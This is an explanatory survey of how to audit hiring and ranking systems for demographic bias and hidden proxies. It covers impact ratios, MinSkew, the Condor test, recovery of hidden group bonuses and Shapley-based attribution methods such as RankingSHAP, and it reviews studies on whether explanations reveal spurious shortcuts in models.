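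Suppose a tool recommends 30 of 100 applicants from group A for a job, and 50 of 100 from group B. The impact ratio for A is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. The overall selection rate is 0.4, so the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.50-0.30}{\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 \times \left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx 2.9,$$

which is above the usual threshold of 1.96. The tool therefore has an adverse impact on A. But suppose that for a second job it recommends 70 of 100 from A and 60 of 100 from B. Pooling the two jobs gives selection rates of 50% and 55% and a ratio of 0.91, and the problem with the first job disappears from view.

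Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this pattern in real hiring data. They obtained about 4.2 million applications, from 3.4 million people, that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The classifier scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Unlike in a ranking, an applicant's result didn't depend on who else applied.

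Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. This agreed with the vendor's earlier analysis, which had found no cause for concern. Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position that had at least 30 applicants who reported their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact after correction for multiple tests (17.6% before). These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 5.3% of positions, which received about 15% of their applications.

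The games had no overt demographic content, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Some aspects of gameplay may have acted as proxies for race, but the ratios can't identify which ones. Co-author Dan Jurafsky said in a Stanford University news article (2026) that "we don't know what is causing these disparities". The study also didn't test whether gameplay predicts job performance, so it can't show whether a feature is spurious or valid. Only about 40% of applicants had reported their race, and the researchers expect that their figures understate the problem.

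A vendor could run much of this analysis before release by scoring past applicants with the new model. In another part of the study, pymetrics ran a sample of about 1,000 applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The auditor must compute selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require the auditor to find the feature behind a low one. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between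 pooled ratios and ratios for each position.

### MinSkew and ranked lists

A median is a crude summary of a ranking. Suppose a ranker orders 50 men and 50 women by placing 25 men first, then all the women, then the other 25 men. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But a recruiter who reads only the first 25 names sees no women.

MinSkew@k instead looks at the first $k$ places. For each group, it compares the group's share of those places with a target share, usually the group's share of all candidates who match the search:

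$$\text{Skew}_g@k = \ln \frac{\text{share of } g \text{ in the top } k}{\text{target share of } g}, \qquad \text{MinSkew}@k = \min_g \text{Skew}_g@k.$$

In the example, the top 40 places contain 25 men and 15 women. Women have 37.5% of the places against a target of 50%, so their skew is ln 0.75, or −0.29. For men it is ln 1.25, or 0.22. MinSkew@40 is the lower value, −0.29, so the worst-off group has 75% of the places it would have in a balanced list. MinSkew@50 is exactly 0, so the result depends heavily on the choice of $k$.

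LinkedIn's engineers introduced this measure for Talent Search, which ranks members for recruiters. In 2019 they reported that a reranking step had raised the average MinSkew@100 from −0.259 to −0.011, or from 77% to 99% of the target share. The step fills each place with the best-scoring candidate from whichever group is furthest behind its target.

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, tested the system from outside, without LinkedIn's permission. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. Forty searches were for general occupations, such as civil engineer, and covered the first 200 results. The other 38 were narrower searches based on job adverts, usually with fewer than 1,000 matches, so they could collect the whole list and calculate the target shares. They repeated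 many of the searches on five consecutive days.

LinkedIn doesn't show candidates' gender or race, so the researchers inferred both from names. Their gender labels agreed with manual labels for 95% of 5,700 profiles. Race was much harder to infer, and even with two categories, non-Hispanic white and everyone else, the automatic labels agreed with manual labels 72% of the time. The results for race showed no consistent pattern.

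In nearly all of the narrower searches, women had less than their share of the first 25 places. The gap mostly closed by about rank 100. Across all the searches with enough data, the estimated average MinSkew was −0.360 at rank 25 and −0.213 at rank 100, both significantly below LinkedIn's figure of −0.011. Women were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25 from one day to another.

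The comparison with −0.011 is weaker evidence than it looks. MinSkew can't be above zero, because if one group is overrepresented another must be underrepresented, so random variation always pulls its average down. When Behzad and colleagues put the candidates in random order, the average skew at rank 100 was still −0.072 for women and −0.037 for men, so even a random ranking would have missed LinkedIn's figure. The comparison suggests that the lists were less tightly balanced than LinkedIn had described, although mislabelled names and hidden profiles may account for some of the difference.

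The direction of the gap is better evidence that the lists favoured men. At rank 25 in the narrower searches, the average skew was −0.144 for women and +0.040 for men. That gap was 0.18, compared with 0.04 in the random orderings.

The researchers used a cheap version of the product that hid members too distant from their own account, and their searches may not resemble those of real recruiters. LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks also stopped them from testing fictitious profiles, so they couldn't trace the gap to any feature. LinkedIn's score combines estimates of how qualified someone is and how likely they are to reply to a recruiter, and a proxy could affect either estimate.

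A perfectly balanced list would not have shown that the ranker avoided proxies either. LinkedIn's reranking step compares candidates only with others of the same gender, so it could produce a balanced list, with MinSkew close to zero, from scores that rely heavily on a proxy for gender.

### Accounting for relevant features

A disparity may have an innocent explanation, such as one group having more relevant experience. *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) presents Condor, a method that tries to allow for this by testing whether a ranking $R$ still depends on a protected attribute $Z$ after accounting for the relevant features $X$. The auditor needs a table of candidates and their final order, but doesn't need to query the ranker.

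The simplest version of the idea is to predict each candidate's rank from $X$, predict $Z$ from $X$, and see whether the errors in the two predictions are correlated. If they are, the ranking contains information about $Z$ that $X$ doesn't explain. Condor does this with similarities between pairs of candidates, so that it can also pick up curved relationships and interactions:

1. Compute how similar each pair of candidates is in $X$, in $Z$ and in rank. This gives three matrices, $K_X$, $K_Z$ and $K_R$.
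2. Remove what $X$ explains by multiplying $K_Z$ and $K_R$ on both sides by $M = I - K_X(K_X + n\varepsilon I)^{-1}$, where $n$ is the number of candidates and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant.
3. Turn the remaining similarities into distances and compute their distance correlation, a score from 0 (no dependence) to 1.
4. Fit a model that predicts $Z$ from $X$, and use it to generate 1,000 artificial versions of $Z$ with no other link to the ranking. The p-value is the share of these that score at least as high as the real $Z$.

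Ferrara and colleagues also test whether the ranking depends on $Z$ when $X is ignored. If it does, they call the influence indirect when the dependence disappears after accounting for $X$, and direct when it remains.

In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Condor gave high p-values when the protected attribute had no direct effect on the scores, and low or borderline ones when it did. The researchers then took real records from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and Adult, a census dataset, and planted an influence of known weight $\beta$:

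$$s = (1-\beta)\,s_X + \beta\, s_Z + \text{noise}.$$

Here $s_X$ is the outcome predicted from the relevant features, and $s_Z$ is the outcome predicted from the protected attributes. When the researchers replaced the protected attributes with random numbers, Condor correctly found no dependence, while two established tests wrongly detected one.

On COMPAS, however, Condor reported no influence when $\beta$ was below 0.5. Ferrara and colleagues count this as correct because the influence was small, but the attributes did enter the scores, so these were misses. The misses may have been minor, because if the protected attributes predict the outcome only weakly, $s_Z$ varies little and moves few people even with a large weight.

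The causal labels assume that the relevant features affect the ranking and not the other way round, that nothing influences the protected attribute, and that the auditor sees everything else that went into the ranking. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. For example, the applicant ranker multiplies scores by 0.7 for graduates of university $U$. Suppose most of those graduates belong to one ethnic group. If the auditor's table contains only merit and ethnicity, a sensitive enough test will find a direct influence of ethnicity, even though ethnicity was not an input to the ranker. If the auditor adds university to the relevant features, the direct influence disappears. The result therefore depends on whether university counts as a legitimate feature, which is the question the auditor needs to decide.

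Condor may be more useful for proxies if the auditor uses the suspected feature, here university, as $Z$ and tests whether the order depends on it after accounting for merit. The causal labels would no longer hold, because many things influence where a person studies. Another feature that correlates with university could also produce a positive result.

### Recovering hidden bonuses

Yan, Shetiya and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses*, address a case in which the auditor doesn't know who belongs to which group. They assume that the ranker computes a weighted sum of the visible features and adds a fixed bonus for members of certain groups:

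$$f(t) = \sum_j w_j\, t_j + \text{bonus}(t).$$

From the features and the order alone, their method tries to recover the weights, the bonuses and the recipients.

In one of their examples, eight university applicants each have a test score and an SAT score. An applicant with scores of 6.0 and 3.2 ranks fourth, while one with 6.9 and 4.2 ranks seventh. If higher scores always help, no choice of weights can produce that order, so the fourth-ranked applicant must have received a bonus.

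The true formula in the example is twice the test score plus the SAT score, with 5 extra points for three underprivileged applicants. The ranking doesn't fully determine this formula, because any bonus between 3.7 and 5.5 gives the same ranking if the weights and recipients stay the same. One recipient comes last with or without the bonus, so the ranking doesn't show that they received it. A larger pool narrows the range of formulas that fit the ranking, because more candidates have similar scores.

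Yan and colleagues write the ranking as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with both continuous and yes-or-no variables. Each candidate's total must exceed the next candidate's. A yes-or-no variable records whether each person received a bonus, and the program limits the number of recipients. A standard solver then looks for values that satisfy every condition.

They tested this on synthetic data and on the marks of about 385,000 candidates in a 2009 Indian entrance exam. In the exam data they planted a bonus of 4 points for women and, in a second test, another of 6 points for underprivileged categories. The solutions exactly recovered the bonuses and who received them. With one bonus, the solver handled 300,000 candidates within its 30-minute limit. The number of features was a tighter constraint, as the solver ran out of time beyond 11 features with 50,000 synthetic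 candidates.

Exact recovery was possible because the rankings came from the same kind of formula the solver assumes, with no noise. The solver wouldn't handle the applicant ranker with the 0.7 factor, because that factor multiplies the score instead of adding to it. For a neural ranker, a failure to find a solution could just mean the formula isn't linear. But where the assumptions hold, the method can point to a proxy nobody suspected, because the auditor can look at what the recipients have in common.

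A developer can usually query their own ranker, so Condor and the bonus method are most useful to an employer that buys a ranker from a vendor and sees only its output.

### From a suspect to a finding

Suppose an employer's screening shows that university predicts ethnicity, and that one ethnic group has an impact ratio of 0.7. The ranker may still not use university, and the disparity may come from merit or some other feature, so these results don't show that university is acting as a proxy. Clean results don't rule out a proxy either, since the classifier may have missed the combination of features that matters, or pooling may have hidden the disparity. Impact ratios and MinSkew also need groups of people to compare, so they can't detect a proxy such as document length. To show that the ranker relies on university, the employer has to test how that input affects the scores, for instance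 by changing it and scoring the same applicants again.

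## How does feature attribution work on a ranked list?

Feature attribution tests all of a ranker's inputs together. The software hides different combinations of features from the model, records how the output changes, and divides the credit for the output among the features. If university gets a large share of the credit for an employer's ranking of job applicants, the employer has a reason to check how the ranker uses it. Most attribution methods began as tools for models that output a single number, such as a house price, so researchers have had to adapt them to rankers, which output an order.

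### Shapley values and masking

The best-known methods rest on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features. Let $F$ be the set of $n$ features and $v(S)$ the model's output when it sees only the features in $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

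The term in square brackets is the feature's marginal contribution, the change in output when $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average marginal contribution of feature $i$ when the features join one at a time in random order. The values of all features sum to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, and a feature that never changes the output gets zero.

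Most rankers can't run with inputs missing, so attribution software masks a feature by replacing its value with one from background data, a sample of typical inputs. It averages the ranker's output over many replacements.

The way an attribution method picks replacement values for hidden features can change the result a great deal. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) compared several ways on a model of house prices in King County, Washington. For one house of 1,360 square feet, marginal masking, which draws replacements without regard to the house's other features, attributed a $97,000 reduction in the predicted price to floor area. Conditional masking, which draws them from houses with similar values for the features still visible, attributed a $316,000 reduction.

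Marginal masking can produce implausible inputs, such as a recent graduate with thirty years of experience. Conditional masking avoids these, but it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use if that feature correlates with one it does. For example, a ranker that uses university but not ethnicity could be falsely flagged as relying on ethnicity because university predicts it. Marginal masking is therefore the better choice for measuring reliance, despite the implausible inputs.

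### One candidate's score and the whole order

In this example, the rule from the talent-search model scores three applicants, multiplying the score by 0.7 for graduates of university $U$. Merit is now the sum of three marks, each between 0 and 1, for skills, experience and grades.

| Applicant | Merit | Attended $U$ | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | Yes | 1.68 | 2 |
| B | 2.0 | No | 2.00 | 1 |
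| C | 1.5 | No | 1.50 | 3 |

Suppose the background data consist of one typical candidate who has merit 2.0 and didn't attend $U$. The attribution explains the drop from that candidate's score of 2.0 to A's 1.68 by changing the candidate's features to A's one at a time. Changing university first lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.4, a change of −0.60. Changing it after merit lowers the score from 2.4 to 1.68, a change of −0.72. University's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.66. The same calculation gives merit +0.34, and the two values add up to the full difference of −0.32.

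These figures also explain why B beats A. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) notes that when a model gives each item a single score, subtracting one item's Shapley values from the other's explains the preference between them. B is identical to the background candidate, so both of its values are zero. Relative to B, A gained 0.34 from merit and lost 0.66 from university. The subtraction also works for reward models, because the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two scores.

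Now suppose all three applicants attended $U$, so the penalty no longer affects the order. A's score is still 1.68, and its explanation still attributes −0.66 to university. Anyone who reads only the score explanations would conclude that university matters a lot to the order.

The feature with the lowest weight can also determine the top of a ranking. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with eight college applicants whose score is 0.4 times their grade average, plus 0.4 times their SAT mark, plus 0.2 times their essay mark. Sorting by the essay mark alone produces the same top four in the same order. This is because the six highest-ranked applicants each have the same combined total of grade and SAT marks, so only the essay mark can separate them.

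### RankingSHAP

RankingSHAP, the method that Heuss and colleagues built their talent-search model to test, explains the order of a whole list. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set $S$ of features to leave visible and draw one candidate from the background data. Overwrite all the other features of every candidate on the list with the values of that background candidate.
2. Rank the altered candidates.
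3. Compare the new order with the original by Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. It is 1 if nothing has moved and −1 if the order has reversed. The average over many background candidates is $v(S)$.
4. Repeat this for other sets of features and average the marginal contributions as in the Shapley formula.

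Every candidate receives the same replacement values, so a masked feature can't help separate them. For the three applicants, whose original order is B, A, C, there are four cases. Tied pairs count as zero.

| Visible features | Scores of A, B, C | New order | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit and university | 1.68, 2.0, 1.5 | B, A, C | 1 |
| Merit | 2.4, 2.0, 1.5 | A, B, C | 1/3 |
| University | 1.4, 2.0, 2.0 | B and C tied, then A | 0 |
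| Neither | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | All tied | 0 |

Masking university moves A above B and leaves the other two pairs unchanged, so tau is (2 − 1)/3. Masking merit keeps B above A, moves C above A, and ties B with C. One pair agrees with the original ranking and one disagrees, so tau is 0.

The two features can be revealed in either order, and each feature's credit is the average of what it adds in the two orders. University adds 0 if it comes first and 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 if it comes second, so its credit is 1/3. Merit adds 1/3 if first and 1 if second, so its credit is 2/3. Without the penalty, merit alone would reproduce the original order and university would get 0.

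A credit of 1/3 doesn't show which applicants university helped or harmed, because tau only measures how far the order has changed. If all three applicants had attended $U$, university would get a credit of 0 even though the penalty was still in the code. RankingSHAP can detect a proxy only on a list where the proxy changes the order, so a developer has to run it on many varied lists.

### How correlated features dilute a warning

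Suppose the employer's database stores the university twice, as a name and as a code, and the ranker takes 15% off for each. An applicant from $U$ still loses 30%, and the original order is still B, A, C. If the software masks one column, A loses only 15% and scores 2.04, just enough to beat B. The penalty therefore changes the order only when merit and both university columns are unmasked.

Each copy adds something only when it comes last of the three, which happens in a third of the orders. It then adds 2/3, so its credit is 2/9. Merit gets the remaining 5/9. Together the copies have more credit than the single column had, 4/9 against 1/3, but each has less than it did. A developer who investigates only features with a credit above 0.3 would have caught the single column but would miss both copies.

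The dilution is worse if the ranker applies the full penalty whenever either column shows $U$. Each copy then gets only 1/9, and masking one copy alone doesn't change anyone's rank, because the other still triggers the penalty.

Masking the two columns together, as if they were one feature, restores the credit of 1/3. Exact copies are easy to group, but real proxies overlap only partly, so a developer has to decide which features belong together before the calculation. Checking which features predict one another can suggest groups.

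Reports that list only the leading features make this problem worse. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit-risk model whose four leading features accounted for 72.3% of the attribution for an average case. A language model explained each case using only those four, so its explanations left out more than a quarter of the attribution on average. A proxy spread over several columns could easily be in the omitted part.

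### The talent-search test

The full talent-search model has two biases. It applies the 0.7 penalty, and it multiplies the scores of applicants who don't meet the job's minimum requirements by 0.1, unless they attended a second, favoured university. Heuss and colleagues ran five queries, each with three or four applicants, and used 100 random candidates as background data.

The researchers compared RankingSHAP with two older approaches. Pointwise SHAP explains each applicant's score separately. Greedy selection starts with no features and, at each step, adds the one that contributes most, up to two features. For each query, they worked out from the model's rules what a good explanation should show.

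| Query | What a good explanation should show | RankingSHAP | Pointwise SHAP | Greedy selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Requirements matter most, university a little | Yes | Yes | No |
| Favoured university | University matters a lot, requirements less than usual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All qualified | Requirements don't matter | Yes | No | Yes |
| International | University matters more than in the average query | Yes | No | No |
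| Penalised university | University matters more than in the average query | Yes | No | No |

All three methods exposed the favour, but only RankingSHAP exposed the penalty. In that query, the best applicant's score falls from 2.27 to 1.59, which puts them third out of four.

The university feature's credit also rose in the international query, which involves neither bias, because the model used the university to convert applicants' grades. To tell that legitimate use from the penalty, someone has to look at the applicants and work out how the model used their universities.

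Heuss and colleagues were unusually well placed to find the biases, because they had written them into the model, designed a query to bring out each one, and knew that university was the feature to watch. Their test shows that the attributions contain evidence of a bias, at least for this one model and very short lists. It doesn't measure how often a developer with hundreds of features and no particular suspicion would catch one. They also calculated attributions for the unbiased model but didn't score the methods on it, so the test doesn't give a false alarm rate either.

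A larger test used two public search datasets, MQ2008 (800 queries, 46 features) and MSLR (10,000 queries, 136 features), with ensembles of decision trees as the rankers. The true importance of each feature in such a ranker is unknown, so the researchers estimated it from 65,536 samples per explanation and checked how closely methods that need less computation matched the estimate. RankingSHAP ranked the three most important features with an average error of 0.1 places on MQ2008 and 0.7 on MSLR. Pointwise SHAP was off by 2.7 and 24.1 places, and random guessing by 21.1 and 66.9.

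The reference values follow RankingSHAP's definition of importance, which gives the method an advantage. The result shows that RankingSHAP approximates this definition well with fewer samples, and that explaining scores is a poor substitute for explaining order when there are many features. Neither collection had a planted proxy.

### RankLIME, RankSHAP and ShaRP

*Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) adapts LIME to ranked lists. LIME makes many small changes to an input, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses the linear model's weights as the explanation. Rank-LIME makes changes that take correlations between features into account, and it fits the linear model with a loss that compares orders instead of scores. In tests on rankers trained on MS MARCO, its linear models reproduced the rankings better than earlier methods did.

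*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) also explains a whole list, but it measures the change by NDCG, a standard score for search results that gives more weight to the top. With the usual discount of $1/\log_2(k+1)$ for place $k$, swapping the documents in places 1 and 2 changes NDCG about 30 times as much as swapping the same two documents in places 9 and 10, whereas Kendall's tau treats both swaps alike. NDCG is probably the more useful measure for a proxy that determines who gets onto the first page.

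The RankSHAP evaluation compared how faithfully RankSHAP and other methods, including RankLIME and RankingSHAP, explained rankings. A study with 30 people also tested whether the attributions matched human intuition. Such a match is of doubtful value when searching for proxies, because a correct attribution to a spurious feature should look strange.

Chowdhury and colleagues also argue that RankingSHAP violates the axioms that define Shapley values. Heuss and colleagues say it satisfies them because it applies the ordinary Shapley method to a single function that ranks the list and computes tau. The credits in the worked example add up to the total, as one axiom requires, so the dispute may be about how to state the axioms for rankings.

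ShaRP explains one candidate's outcome by masking only that candidate's features and leaving the competitors unchanged. It can explain the candidate's score, rank, presence in the top $k$, or win over a particular rival. Pliatsika and colleagues applied it to a ranking of 189 American computer science departments by publications in four areas. For Texas A&M, interdisciplinary work contributed most to the score, and theory lowered it. But systems research contributed most to the rank, and theory raised it slightly. They evaluated ShaRP through case studies like this one, measurements of how well the attributions account for the outcomes, and a usability study in which it helped people understand the department ranking. This kind of explanation is more relevant to a rejected applicant than RankingSHAP's, which describes the whole list.

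Attribution methods often disagree because they define importance in so many ways. In the credit-risk study, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but Kendall's tau between their orderings of those eight was only 0.43. LIME's top feature came eleventh under SHAP. *Local Point-wise Explanations of LambdaMART* examined a widely used type of tree-based ranker on three search datasets and found no technique that was faithful on every measure and dataset. If two methods disagree about a suspect feature, one of them may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things.

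### The cost of the calculation

An exact Shapley value requires an output for every possible set of visible features. Three features have 8 such sets, and the 136 features in MSLR have about $10^{41}$. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general. TreeSHAP, a method for decision trees, uses the trees' structure to avoid enumerating the sets. TreeSHAP works for a candidate's score, but not for tau, which depends on the whole list.

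Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, studied when exact attributions can feasibly be calculated for simple rankers, such as those that sort by a weighted sum. When the change in ranking is measured by Kendall's tau, an efficient exact method exists if the data are small whole numbers. For ordinary numbers with many digits, the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large class of difficult puzzles. When the change is measured by the largest move by any candidate, the exact calculation is hard in general. These results also apply to masking whole columns, as RankingSHAP does.

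Sampling avoids this problem. Standke and colleagues show that it can bring the error below any fixed amount in a reasonable time in every case they studied. But halving the error takes roughly four times as many samples, so measuring small credits takes many samples. If two copies of a proxy have a credit of 0.01 each, an error of 0.02 hides both. Heuss and colleagues had to make a similar compromise on MSLR, cutting the background data from 100 samples to 20 to save time.

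### Testing attributions by masking

When nobody knows which features a ranker relies on, researchers often test an attribution by masking the features it identifies and measuring how much worse the ranking gets. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (Cao, Dombe and colleagues, 2026), a study from Walmart, used this test to find out whether language models can identify the features behind a recommendation. The rankers predicted which groceries a customer would buy again, using 28 features such as how often and how recently the customer had bought the item.

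For each customer and item, a language model with no access to the ranker read the feature values and chose three features as the most important. The researchers compared its choices with the top three from TreeSHAP, from integrated gradients (an attribution method for neural networks) and from a random draw. They replaced each chosen feature with its median value and ranked the items again. The table gives the resulting fall in NDCG over the first five places for a tree-based ranker. Before the replacement, the ranker's NDCG was between 0.65 and 0.72.

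| Source of the three masked features | Instacart | Dunnhumby | Walmart's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.007 | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.039 | 0.084 | 0.126 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.036 | 0.112 | 0.147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.012 | −0.015 | 0.074 |
| GPT-4o | 0.046 | −0.032 | 0.059 |
| GPT-4o, revised prompt | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.102 |

The language models' choices were sometimes as good as the attributions and sometimes no better than chance. The revised prompt, which added percentiles to the raw values, helped on Walmart's data but not reliably elsewhere. Each dataset had only 100 test customers, so small differences mean little. Both language models are now old, and a newer one might choose better, but it would still be guessing which features ought to matter, which is a poor way to find a spurious proxy because such a feature, by definition, ought not to matter.

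The explanations also sounded more reliable than they were. On Instacart, 99.6% of the numbers in GPT-4o's explanations matched the customer's data, but the explanations sometimes cited features that had little to do with the ranking.

The integrated gradients came from a separate neural network, yet on two datasets they beat TreeSHAP, which analysed the ranker being tested. This suggests that an attribution method can do well on the test by picking features that predict purchases well in general, as well as features that this ranker uses. Cao and colleagues also warn that leaving correlated features unmasked can make the fall look smaller than it should, as in the example where masking one copy of the university column changed nobody's rank.

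The test has a further problem with proxies, because it counts a fall in quality as success. If the employer wants merit, the correct order of the three applicants is A, B, C. Masking university produces that order, so quality rises, and the test would mark an attribution that correctly named university as a failure. To check whether a ranker relies on a suspected proxy, a developer should measure how far masking it moves the order from the original, whether the new order is better or worse.

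## Do explanations reveal a proxy that nobody suspected?

Masking the university column helps only a developer who already suspects the university. Advocates of feature attribution usually argue that it works without a prior suspicion, because a developer can read explanations of some of the model's outputs and notice a feature that shouldn't matter. Researchers have tested this by planting a shortcut in a model and checking whether explanations expose it. Almost all of the models were classifiers of images, text or sound, so the results apply only partly to rankers.

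### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer does not know that the model relies on a hospital's text tag in the images.

To recreate this situation, they trained neural networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and to identify dog breeds. In each task, they added a signal to the training images of one class, which was a text tag, a pair of stripes, or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the network had not assigned to that class and measured the share that it then assigned to it. They called a network spurious if this share was above 0.85, and normal if it was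 below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

On images, an attribution is a heat map of the pixels that influenced the output. The researchers compared heat maps with a standard index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. An ideal map for a spurious network highlights the planted signal and nothing else. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays, with four attribution methods that all work from the gradient, meaning the output's sensitivity to each pixel:

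| Measure | Maps compared | Better if | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious network on tagged images, and the ideal map | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal networks on untagged images | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal networks on tagged images | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
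| False alarm, second version | Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal map | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

An engineer who looked at explanations of tagged images would often have seen the tag highlighted, but it was also highlighted for networks that ignored it. In the dog task, the plain gradient map of a normal network matched the ideal map better than the spurious network's did (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. Explanations did even worse on blur, where known-signal detection ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all tasks and methods, so even an engineer who suspected blur would have struggled to confirm it.

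The cause-for-concern measure is for an engineer who sees only untagged images, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert this engineer. But apart from guided backpropagation, the scores for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42 in all three tasks, which is roughly weak similarity on their scale, so the two networks' maps did look different. That difference is hard to interpret, because two normal networks trained from different random starting points would also produce somewhat different maps. An engineer with one suspect model also has no normal version to compare it with.

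### Concepts and training examples as detectors

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't produce heat maps. One of them, concept activation, measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The software trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal representations of those images from its representations of others. The classifier gives a direction for the concept, and the software measures how the class score changes along it.

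When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, the method detected the network's reliance on it and raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps did, but it failed on blur. When they supplied only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of spurious and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. The method can therefore confirm that a network uses a suspected proxy, but it doesn't reveal one that nobody suspected. The researchers also tried software that cuts images into segments and uses them as candidate concepts, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and didn't help with stripes or blur.

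Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected the model's error on a given test image. When a network relied on a spurious tag, the most influential training images for a tagged X-ray were disproportionately tagged too. This is a useful clue, but the engineer has to choose a tagged X-ray to find it. A common quality check for this method measures the share of influential images that belong to the correct class. That share rose when the network relied on the tag, so the check could give false reassurance.

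### How people rated the models

The same study recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of the two groups received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
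|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores gave the spurious model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues therefore concluded that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for.

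Rejecting the model is a demanding standard, though, and the ratings are somewhat more encouraging. Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations rated the spurious model 3, while those who saw only predictions rated it 4, and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. Influential images may have just made people more cautious, since people who saw them also gave the normal model a 3. With heat maps and concept scores, only the spurious model's rating fell, so these explanations seem to have conveyed some information about that model.

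A median rating doesn't show how many people caught the spurious signal. A median of 3 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that the group was split between people who rejected the model and people who trusted it. A low rating also doesn't mean that the person had worked out what the signal was.

### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) challenged the way Adebayo and colleagues had measured success. They used a trained classifier to tell spurious networks from normal ones by their heat maps, rather than comparing the maps by eye or with a similarity index. For each planted artefact (a small square, a stripe or noise), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on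 single explanations from the other 60 networks. The explainer's score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where guessing would give 50%.

| Type of explanation | 2D shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The classifier was often right about heat maps in which a person would see nothing unusual. With 3D shapes, it was at least 98% accurate on heat maps of images that had no artefact and belonged to a class unconnected with the artefact.

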